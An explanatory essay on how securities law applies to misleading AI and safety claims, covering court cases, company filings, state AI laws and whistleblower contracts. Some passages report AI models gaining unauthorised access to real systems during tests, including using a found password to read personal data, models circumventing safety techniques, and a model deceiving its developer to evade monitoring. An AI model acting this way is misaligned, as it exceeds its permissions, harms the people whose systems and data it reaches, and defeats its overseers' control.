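Nvidia's objection has some merit, because an expert's estimate can be wrong and internal reports may not have contained the same figure. An employee who had read the reports could have largely settled the matter. For example, a sales analyst might have said that the report for March 2018 attributed 40 percent of GeForce sales to miners, and that she had emailed it to Huang.

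### GitLab, Sema4 and Opendoor

Investors alleged that GitLab, which sells software-development tools, had exaggerated what its AI features could do. A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in August 2025 (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026, *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*). The judge found that the statements were forecasts or puffery, and noted how often executives had said "we believe", "we think" or "we feel".

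Three former GitLab employees said the AI did not perform as well as the company claimed, but none identified a particular feature that fell short or explained how it did. Their accounts would have been more useful if one had said, for instance, that the code-review feature missed half of the known faults in an internal test in May. Even that detail would have helped only if the company had made a public claim about code review that the test result contradicted.

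Sema4, a genetic-testing company, promoted a "health intelligence platform" that would produce personalised health insights from patients' data. Former employees said that the platform never existed and that the company could not use data in the way it described. It's easier to contradict a claim that a product exists than a claim that it works well. A federal judge in Connecticut let the suit proceed. Dechert's *Securities and Derivative Litigation* (2026) treats it as an AI-washing case and predicts that investors' lawyers will recruit more former technical staff. Shah and colleagues left Sema4 out of their count because they found no allegations specifically about AI.

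Investors sued Opendoor, which buys and resells houses, alleging that it had exaggerated how well its pricing algorithm could adjust to changes in the housing market. The market weakened in 2022, and Opendoor began to lose money on many of the houses it sold. In 2025 it agreed to pay $39 million to settle the suit.

Zillow ran a similar house-buying business and closed it after its pricing model failed. It argued that investors could not sue as a class because the bad news it later announced did not match its earlier statements closely enough. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in September 2025. As Dechert explains, the later announcement does not have to mention the earlier statement, as long as it reveals facts the company had concealed.

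### Self-driving claims at Tesla and Cruise

Investors sued Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, over statements about self-driving technology between 2019 and 2023. In the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), three judges upheld the dismissal of the case. They found that the investors had not adequately alleged that any of the statements was false:

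- **Safety.** The investors took Musk to mean that the technology drove more safely than a person. The judges pointed out that Tesla required "a fully attentive driver", so the claim was that a driver with the technology was safer than a driver without it. Figures on how often drivers had to intervene did not disprove that.
- **Capability.** Musk had called the system "capable of zero intervention drives". The judges did not take this to mean that it had reached full autonomy, particularly as he had said that he still had to intervene.
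- **Timing.** At least half of his predictions about full autonomy were clearly opinions, and the investors had not shown that he disbelieved them.

The case also failed on scienter. Musk had said he was deeply involved in engineering, but the investors could not link this involvement to any specific information that contradicted his statements. Two former employees described things they had seen themselves, but the investors could only speculate about what Musk knew and when. Musk had also sold many of his shares, but the judges noted that he sold them after the bad news was public and for an innocent reason, to raise cash to buy Twitter.

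The decision is not binding precedent. The judges refused to rehear the case in January 2026, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

Investors had more success in a suit over Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. GM's shareholders sued over what GM and Cruise had said about the technology and the crash. The table shows how a federal judge in Michigan ruled on the main statements in March 2025 in *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, published on FindLaw.

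| Statement | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cars are "fully driverless" | Dismissed | The companies had explained that this meant no driver in the car |
| The cars operate with "the human out of the loop" | Dismissed | The statement could mislead, but nothing showed that the speaker knew how much remote staff did |
| The cars have "Level 4" autonomy | Allowed to proceed against Cruise and two of its executives | The alleged facts contradicted a published definition |
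| The cars are "safer than a human driver" | Dismissed | The investors gave no comparable facts about human drivers |
| The car stopped after hitting the pedestrian | Allowed to proceed against Cruise and its chief executive | They knew it had then dragged her |

Under an engineering society's classification, a "Level 4" car must do all the driving in the conditions it is designed for and bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong. The investors alleged that Cruise's cars often stalled in traffic and that staff had to retrieve them. After the crash, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, acknowledged that remote operators assisted the cars 2 to 4 percent of the time.

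Pao and colleagues argue that "Level 4" and "fully driverless" meant essentially the same thing, and that the claim about "Level 4" survived because judges lack the expertise to assess technical claims early in a case. The opinion suggests instead that the result depended on how each term was defined. The judge found that the investors had alleged facts contradicting two requirements in the published definition of "Level 4", but none contradicting the companies' own explanation of "fully driverless". An employee who doubts a public claim should therefore find out whether the company, or a standard it refers to, defines the important words.

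The claim about human drivers failed because the investors had plenty of examples of dangerous driving by Cruise's cars but no evidence of how often people drive just as badly. The same problem could arise with many statements about AI. Suppose an AI developer says its coding agent introduces fewer security flaws than human programmers do. A list of 500 flaws introduced by the agent would not show that this is false. An internal study that found 12 flaws per thousand changes by the agent and 7 per thousand by people would be much better evidence.

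#### Who had seen the reports at Cruise

The judge found a strong inference of scienter for Vogt and Cruise's chief operating officer, Wayne West. According to the complaint, both received monthly reports on how often remote operators intervened and briefings on the most serious safety assessments, and both could consult a database of employees' safety concerns. The judge contrasted this with the Tesla case, in which investors had not identified the documents that Musk received.

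The judge dismissed the "Level 4" claims against GM's chief executive, Mary Barra. Barra sat on Cruise's board, received quarterly reports and spoke to its then chief executive every week, but the investors could not show that she had seen the particular facts that made the cars fall short of Level 4. An employee's report is therefore more useful if it records who received each warning as well as what the warning was about.

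After the crash, Cruise gave journalists an account that left out the dragging. A law firm's internal investigation found that Vogt had insisted on approving any video or media statement. Cruise argued that its statements to journalists were unconnected to trading in GM's shares. The judge disagreed, because the statements appeared in widely read media and analysts would have considered them when valuing GM. By the same reasoning, an employee of an AI developer owned by a larger company, such as Google DeepMind, could report a misleading press statement about an accident even if the statement doesn't mention the parent company or its shares.

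The judge has since dismissed the remaining claims against GM itself and its officers, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026) by Paul, Weiss, the law firm that represented GM. At the end of May 2026, the investors asked for permission to sue as a class, according to Kim (2026), in *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit*.

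### Boeing's assurances about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. In September 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million to settle SEC charges over what they had told the public. Neither party admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

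After the first crash, Boeing issued a press release that called the 737 MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC found that an internal review had already identified MCAS as a safety issue and that Boeing was working on a fix. After the second crash, Muilenburg said publicly that there had been no gap in the aircraft's certification process. According to the SEC, he knew by then of evidence that Boeing had not told the aviation regulator everything it should have about MCAS.

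The first statement sounds like puffery, and a private lawsuit over it might have failed. It compares the aircraft with every other aircraft, so investors could have faced the same difficulty as with Cruise's "safer than a human driver". But the context made the statement more definite, because Boeing was answering public doubts about one model after a fatal crash and had a written internal finding on the same subject. The SEC also charged only negligence, under Section 17(a). The case settled, so no court decided whether the SEC was right.

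In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in mid-air. Investors sued, alleging that Boeing had falsely assured them that it was putting safety first. In July 2026 a federal appeals court reversed an order that had let them sue as a class. The judges held that the investors had not adequately explained how they would calculate damages, according to Cornerstone Research's midyear report.

Investors in such a case have to estimate how much a false statement raised the share price on each day. Suppose Boeing's shares traded at $200, but would have traded at $188 if investors had known about its safety problems. Someone who bought that day overpaid by $12. The overpayment is particularly hard to calculate after an accident, when the share price may fall partly because investors learn that the company misled them and partly because the accident itself will be expensive. The SEC does not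 have to prove investors' losses, so an employee's evidence about a safety claim may be more useful to the agency than to a class action.

### Companies' published accounts of their own rules and security

Some companies publish detailed descriptions of how they work, which their employees can compare with what happens in practice. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave internal documents to the SEC and *The Wall Street Journal*. The documents showed that Facebook exempted many prominent users from its normal enforcement of content rules, although it had said the rules applied to everyone.

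Investors sued Facebook, now called Meta. In September 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed some of their claims but kept those about whether the company applied its rules consistently and about Instagram's effect on young people, according to Goodwin's *Securities Snapshot* (2025). Because of Haugen, these investors could use the kind of internal documents that Nvidia's investors lacked.

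The SEC's fraud claims against SolarWinds, the hacked software company, concerned a similar document. For several years before SolarWinds disclosed the attack in 2020, its website carried a "Security Statement" that said the company used strong passwords and limited which employees could reach sensitive systems.

In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, citing messages and presentations by the company's staff. In 2018 an engineer warned that the company's remote access system was "not very secure". In an internal presentation, Brown described a "very vulnerable state" of security for critical assets. In 2020 a security manager wrote that SolarWinds was far from being a security-minded company.

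The warning about remote access is more useful as evidence than the 2020 message because it concerns a particular control, so an investigator can compare it with what the Security Statement promised about access. The 2020 message expresses frustration, and staff at many well-run companies could have written it. SolarWinds' supporters, including a group of security executives, argued that staff would stop writing candid warnings if the SEC used them as evidence of fraud. The concern is reasonable, but a company can avoid much of the problem by correcting its public statement when staff say it is wrong.

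In July 2024 a federal judge in New York allowed the SEC's fraud claims over SolarWinds' Security Statement to proceed. According to McDermott's *SEC Faces Headwinds in SolarWinds Cybersecurity Litigation*, he found that the SEC had adequately alleged that the company misrepresented its passwords and access controls. If the allegations were true, the company fell "way short of even basic requirements". He dismissed the fraud claims about other statements because he found those statements too general. They included blog posts, podcasts and press releases, some of which emphasised the company's commitment to high security, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SDNY Court Dismisses Several SEC Claims Against SolarWinds and its CISO*.

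SolarWinds wrote the Security Statement for customers and first published it before the company's shares were listed. Fenwick's *SEC v. SolarWinds* explains that the statement could still mislead investors because it stayed on the public website after the listing. An AI developer's account of how it protects its model weights could mislead investors in the same way, even if the developer wrote it to reassure customers or governments. "We take security extremely seriously" would probably be too general, but "Only 40 employees can access the weights" would be specific enough, and an access log could show whether it was true.

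SolarWinds continued to deny that the Security Statement was false, and argued that occasional lapses did not make a general description of its practices untrue. The SEC dropped the case before a jury could consider that argument. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says only that the agency did so "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Investors had already settled their own suit against SolarWinds for $26 million in 2022. An employee with similar evidence can still cite the 2024 ruling, but would be asking the SEC to act after it chose not to take this case to trial.

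## AI developers' safety statements and filings compared with reported conduct

SolarWinds published one short statement about its security, while the leading AI developers publish hundreds of pages about how they test their models and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. Employees can compare these pages with what happens at work, then check whether the company made the same claims to investors.

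### Where developers describe their safety practices

Safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, mostly set out what a developer plans to do. Each lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a certain level of capability. But a sentence such as "we test every model before release" describes current practice, and a test log can show that it is false.

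AI developers revise their safety frameworks, and the frameworks contain exceptions. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safety measures were ready. OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. An employee who checks a company's conduct against an old version of its framework, or overlooks an exception, may report a discrepancy that does not exist.

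Developers also publish a report, often called a system card or model card, on each major model. These reports are easier to check because they describe tests that have already happened. If a report states that outside experts tested the model for two weeks, the experts' access records will show whether they did.

Investor presentations are shorter and usually less cautious than model reports. A developer might reduce a 200-page model report to a slide that reads "no critical failures in safety testing". If the report describes three critical failures that engineers fixed before release, the slide is false or at best a half-truth. The report is public, so an employee would only need to give the SEC the slide.

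SEC filings are the most carefully worded of these documents, because lawyers review each sentence and the company is liable for errors.

### AI risks in annual reports

Few listed companies mentioned AI as a risk until recently. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024, while the share that mentioned it when describing their business rose from 12 percent to nearly 25 percent.

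The researchers checked 385 matches from the search by hand and found only two that had nothing to do with AI. Counting words cannot show what a company warned about, so they also read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies' reports for 2024. They chose the ten largest US technology companies, 20 companies at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time and did not describe AI as part of their business. Two researchers labelled each sentence independently.

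On average, a report contained 11 sentences about legal risks from AI, eight about competition, five about harm to society and two about reputation. None of the 50 companies, which included Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, mentioned dangerous AI capabilities. Alphabet's subsidiary Google DeepMind had published a framework for detecting such capabilities in May 2024, months before Alphabet filed its annual report for that year. The omission suggests that the people who write a company's safety framework and the people who write its annual report can have very different ideas of which risks matter, but it was not in itself fraud.

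Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also found that the large technology companies tended to blame harm on misuse by others and described flaws in their own systems in general or hypothetical terms. The researchers did not measure how common such language was, and their sample of 50 companies was small.

### Anthropic's S-1 and SpaceX's prospectus

Anthropic took a very different approach in the S-1 it published on October 26, 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the S-1's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when it went public.

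Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also reports that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and read an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

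Some of the warnings concern Anthropic's ability to keep control. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. They have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

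SpaceX had to cover xAI's products in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It warns that features of xAI's chatbot Grok, such as "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode, present "heightened risks", including exploitative images and misinformation. It also discloses investigations and lawsuits over allegations that people used its AI to create explicit images without consent and sexualised images of children. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images, according to WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

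The table gives examples from both filings of what each company presents as fact and what it presents as a possibility, a distinction that is useful to employees. Some of the Anthropic examples come from ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

| Company | Presented as having happened | Presented as a possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People or models have circumvented its safeguards | Safeguards may fail to work as intended |
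| Anthropic | Models entered real systems without permission during tests | Misaligned models could undermine its safety research |
| Anthropic | Its best models could meaningfully help someone develop dangerous weapons | AI could progress beyond its ability to evaluate new models |
| SpaceX | Authorities are investigating sexualised images made with its AI | Further investigations, penalties and lawsuits |
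| SpaceX | It has lost access to certain markets | App stores could remove its apps |
| SpaceX | Attackers have disrupted or entered its computer systems | Someone could steal source code or model weights |

An employee is more likely to find a problem in the right-hand column. For example, if someone had already stolen xAI's model weights when SpaceX went public, investors could argue that it was misleading to describe theft only as a risk. Facebook's investors made a similar argument over Cambridge Analytica.

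SpaceX seems to have anticipated that argument. It states at the start of its risk factors that it mentions past events only as examples, and that readers should not infer whether other risks "have or have not occurred in the past". This disclaimer may help the company in a dispute over a minor omission, but it is unlikely to excuse a specific warning that hides a major event, because courts consider whether the whole document would mislead a reasonable investor.

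Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company's filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's own willingness to pay for safety. He notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, in a sentence that begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been much blunter, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent.

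This contrast would be a weak basis for a securities claim. Amodei's estimate is an opinion, and he has stated it publicly, so investors could already take it into account. A company's confidential estimate of a particular model's chance of causing a serious accident would matter much more if it conflicted with the filing.

### State laws that make safety frameworks binding

Until 2026, American AI developers could generally treat their safety frameworks as voluntary. A company that ignored its own framework could say that the framework was a statement of intent and that circumstances had changed. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, makes that defense much harder to use. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

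These large developers must publish a framework and comply with it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. Broadly, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

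SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties to publish a framework. The state's attorney general can sue over false statements and missing reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. From 2028, it will require large developers to get an annual independent audit, a requirement the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first among the states.

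Breaking one of these laws is not automatically securities fraud, but the laws matter to investors in two main ways. First, a company that says in a prospectus that it "complies with applicable AI laws" now implies that it follows its own framework. Second, the laws create dated records that the company's investor documents can contradict.

Some of these records are confidential. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. Suppose a developer reports such an incident to California on March 3, and on March 20 tells investors in a private funding round that it has "never had a loss-of-control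 incident". The investors can't see the state report, but the staff who prepared it can. The company would find it difficult to argue that the incident was trivial after officially classifying it as critical.

The fines are too small to matter to investors in a leading developer. Anthropic, for example, earned $1 million in revenue about every 16 minutes on average in the first half of 2026. A violation is more likely to be material because of what it reveals about a product or how customers and regulators react. SB 53 is also not meant to protect shareholders, since a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards its $1 billion threshold for property damage.

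### Reported discrepancies at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Journalists and campaigners have reported several differences between what AI developers said about safety and what happened inside the companies. No court or agency has found that any of the four cases below was securities fraud, but they show what an employee would have to add to a news story to make a useful tip.

#### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex

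In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework and SB 53. The group said that the framework required safeguards against a high-risk model behaving deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place before the release.

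OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that its framework was ambiguously worded and required the extra safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do that.

The Midas Project worked from public documents, so it could not show how OpenAI's staff understood the requirement before the release. An internal checklist from January that treated the safeguards as mandatory would undermine the company's explanation, while a memo from that month setting out the narrower reading would support it.

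To bring a securities claim, the SEC would also need a statement to investors. OpenAI was raising private capital around that time, so an assurance to those investors that it always followed its framework would fall under the antifraud rules. The SEC would also have to show that the breach was material. That could be difficult, because OpenAI had disclosed the model's risk level and published its reasons for not applying the safeguards.

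#### The SEC's inquiry into what OpenAI told investors

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors. He returned within days. At the time, employees were preparing to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2024 that the SEC was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors. The agency had sent the company a subpoena in December and was looking at Altman's internal communications. Some people familiar with the inquiry called it a predictable response to the board's statement. The newspaper's sources did not identify any specific statement the SEC considered misleading.

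Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later said that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. OpenAI responded by citing a review in which the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, and not out of concern about product safety, the company's finances or its statements to investors.

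WilmerHale's conclusion concerns the board's reasons for acting, so it does not establish that everything OpenAI told investors was accurate. But Toner's account does not show that investors were misled. A chief executive who gives directors false information about safety reviews may breach his duties to the company, but he deceives investors only if the information reaches them or affects what the company tells them.

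An employee could have supplied the missing evidence by showing that the share sale documents contained the same inaccurate description. The SEC has not publicly charged anyone over the matter. It seldom announces when it closes an inquiry, so the public cannot tell whether it found nothing wrong or could not prove a case.

#### Doubts about unreleased models

On November 24, 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down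 or hold back.

In its S-1, the obvious document to compare with this report, Anthropic had already warned investors that its models were getting harder to monitor and that its safety measures might not keep pace. An investor who claimed that the company hid the general problem would therefore have a weak case. Employees' doubts about a release are opinions, and companies do not normally have to disclose internal disagreements.

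Anthropic warned that misaligned behaviour in internal use could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls". If a model had already done that in a serious way before the S-1 took effect in November, the wording could have misled investors. The Axios report does not show that this happened. An employee would need to know which model escaped which control, when it happened, and whether the people responsible for the S-1 knew. The S-1's disclosure of the earlier incidents during cybersecurity tests might not protect the company, because a model that evades controls during everyday work is arguably a different problem.

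OpenAI's staff may have left a clearer record. *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that some had emailed warnings about monitoring during tests. But someone would still need to find a statement to investors about monitoring that the emails contradict.

#### xAI before SpaceX's listing

In January 2026, after users had used Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, xAI's social network X announced technical measures to prevent this. Reuters journalists then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues. In the first round, it produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts, even when the journalists said the people in the photographs had not consented. xAI replied with its standard press message, which accuses traditional media of lying.

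Former employees told The Verge in February that xAI neglected safety, and one called safety a "dead org" at the company. Elon Musk held that safety is everyone's job and does not need a separate department.

SpaceX acquired xAI that month. Before SpaceX published its prospectus, former OpenAI employees and several AI safety groups wrote an open letter to potential investors about "unpriced risks" at xAI. The signatories included Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley, according to WIRED's *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI’s Poor Safety Record Could Complicate SpaceX’s IPO* (2026). The signatories acknowledged some recent improvements at xAI. They mainly asked for more information so that investors could "reasonably price" SpaceX's involvement in AI, as quoted in JBizNews' *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh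 xAI Risks*.

SpaceX's prospectus partly met that request by disclosing the investigations and the risks of Grok's less restricted modes, so it would be hard to argue that SpaceX hid the scandal. X's January announcement is a more promising subject for a tip because it made a definite claim about what Grok could no longer do. But it came before SpaceX owned xAI, so the SEC would need to show either that the claim was connected to a sale of shares in X's parent company or that SpaceX repeated it to its own investors. The SEC would also need to know whether xAI's staff had tested the measures before announcing them. If they had, and believed the measures worked, the failure Reuters found would not prove that anyone meant to mislead.

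Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports a separate complaint about the accounts. SOC Investment Group, which represents shareholders, wrote to the SEC about information missing from the filing. It asked, among other things, whether SpaceX had considered testing xAI's assets for impairment, which means checking whether they are worth less than the accounts show. A finance employee might be able to answer that question with an internal valuation. This evidence would also be easier to use than a description of a neglected safety team, because accounting rules specify when a company must test for impairment.

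### Do safety failures harm investors or the public?

If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the main victim is the patient, not a shareholder. Critics of securities class actions object that lawyers can turn almost any corporate misconduct into a fraud case by arguing that the company should have told its shareholders about it. The *Bloomberg* columnist Matt Levine has a running joke that "everything is securities fraud".

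The objection has some force, because compensation in such a case goes to shareholders even when other people suffered most of the harm. But harm to the public often costs investors money too. SpaceX has lost access to some markets because of regulatory action, and Anthropic's customers could leave if its models attack their systems. A developer's marketing can strengthen this connection. Anthropic attracts business customers by emphasising safety, as Ortutay notes, so evidence that its safety work is worse than it claims could threaten its sales. The same evidence might matter less to investors in a company that had never presented itself as careful.

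For the largest risks, however, investors' interests and the public's separate. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so the most they can expect to lose is:

0.02 × $200 billion = $4 billion

The total expected damage is 2 percent of $1 trillion, or $20 billion. Even if the company paid out everything it was worth, other people would bear $16 billion of that damage. If the disaster were twice as large, the expected damage would rise to $40 billion, but shareholders' expected loss would still be $4 billion. Insurance would not make up the difference. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

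In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI companies should also publish a prospectus for the public, covering the risks to people who aren't investors. A share price cannot reflect the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to trade. In September, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would word a warning about that risk.

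Some investors have a reason to care about the other $16 billion. A pension fund that owns shares in almost every listed company would also suffer if an AI developer damaged banks and hospitals. But courts usually ask whether a fact matters to someone deciding about shares in the company that made the statement, so this argument is hard to use in a fraud case.

Securities law works reasonably well for safety failures that would lose a company customers, licences or a large share of its value. It is poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe that would mostly harm people other than the company's investors. State laws such as SB 53 address that risk more directly, though their penalties are small. An employee who is mainly worried about a catastrophe may need to report to a state authority as well as the SEC, and should explain to the SEC what the problem could cost investors.

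### How far broad warnings protect a company

A company with 93 pages of risk factors can argue that it warned investors about almost everything, and for many complaints that will be a good defence. For example, Anthropic stated that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", so an investor would struggle to claim that another circumvention was a surprise.

A general warning that safeguards can fail protects a company less when the company has made a more definite claim elsewhere. If it falsely states on its website that "no user has ever obtained weapons instructions from our newest model", the warning does not correct that claim. The company would have to show that investors had received the correct information clearly enough to outweigh the false statement.

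Lawyers for investors sometimes argue that a company used a long filing to hide an important fact among many unimportant ones. Anthropic's risk factors would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. But this argument rarely succeeds when professional analysts have read the document, and journalists found the most alarming parts of Anthropic's S-1 on the day it appeared.

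There is a good case for encouraging this kind of candour, because if courts treated every detailed warning as an admission, companies would go back to the vague language that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found in annual reports. When a company has warned investors at length, an employee's report is more useful if its facts are more specific or more serious than the warnings. For example, "Our safeguards fail in 40 percent of attempts, and the board saw that figure in September" would add something to Anthropic's admission that "Our safeguards are imperfect" would not.

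### Exaggerating a model's power or danger

Companies can mislead investors by exaggerating how dangerous a model is, because a claim about danger is often also a claim about capability. For example, a developer might tell venture capital funds that its model is too dangerous to release because it can break into any bank, and the funds may then value the model highly. If the model had broken into only three of 40 simulated networks in internal tests, the statement would be similar to other AI washing, and the test results would be the main evidence.

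A sincere prediction of danger is not fraud, even if it turns out to be wrong. In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying it feared misuse, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. It released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could have been sincere and mistaken.

Exaggerating a danger can harm people who sell shares as well as people who buy them. For example, a private developer might tell its staff that regulators are likely to ban its best model, then buy their shares at a low price while its lawyers are advising that a ban is unlikely. Staff who sold would lose money because of the false warning.

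Mowshowitz's criticism of Anthropic raises the reverse possibility, that a company understates what it is prepared to give up for safety. Investors who expect a new model every few months would want to know if executives had decided to keep the next one internal for a year. According to Axios, staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company does not have to announce every option it considers, but such a plan could become material before it is final, as the merger talks in *Basic* could. A sales forecast that still included the withheld model would then be a problem, even if withholding it was right for safety.

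## Complaints by AI employees, silencing agreements and protection from retaliation

An employee who knows that a company misled its investors may have signed a contract that seems to forbid reporting it. Such a contract can violate securities law even if the company has not misled investors. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from obstructing reports to the agency, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *SEC Charges Privately Held Company for Restrictive Separation Agreements* (2023). The best-known SEC complaint by AI employees, filed against OpenAI in 2024, relied on this rule.

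### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. Anyone who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the terms would have indefinitely barred former staff from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

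One or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC in June. On July 1 their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, asking for a prompt investigation. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* reports that Congress received a copy of the letter and Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave it to the press. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn Attorney for Confidential AI Whistleblower*, Kohn (2024) said the complaint also asked the SEC to investigate any misconduct that the contracts had deterred employees from disclosing, but he did not publicly identify any.

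Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists the four contract terms the letter objected to. The table shows how each could deter someone from reporting and gives an earlier case in which the SEC objected to something similar.

| Alleged term | How it could deter a report | Earlier SEC case |
|---|---|---|
| No disparaging the company, without an exception for the SEC | Telling the SEC that the company lied to investors is disparaging | Brink's, a security company, paid $400,000 in 2022 |
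| No giving confidential information to federal authorities without the company's consent | The company learns who wants to report and can refuse | KBR, an engineering company, paid $130,000 in 2015 |
| No disclosing the agreement itself | The SEC cannot easily see the contract that breaks its rule | J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in 2024 over agreements with clients |
| No collecting whistleblower awards | The employee loses the financial reward for taking a risk | BlueLinx, a building-products distributor, paid $265,000 in 2016 |

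These companies all settled, so their cases show how the SEC reads the rule, not how a court would. The KBR case is the most useful for judging OpenAI's position. The SEC penalised KBR even though the company had agreed to rewrite the clause and the SEC said it knew of nobody whom KBR had stopped from reporting. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that it had withdrawn its terms or never enforced them.

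Kohn asked the SEC to make OpenAI do four things:

- hand over every contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement
- tell current and former staff about the violations and about their right to contact the SEC
- pay a fine for each improper agreement
- correct the culture of secrecy that the contracts had created.

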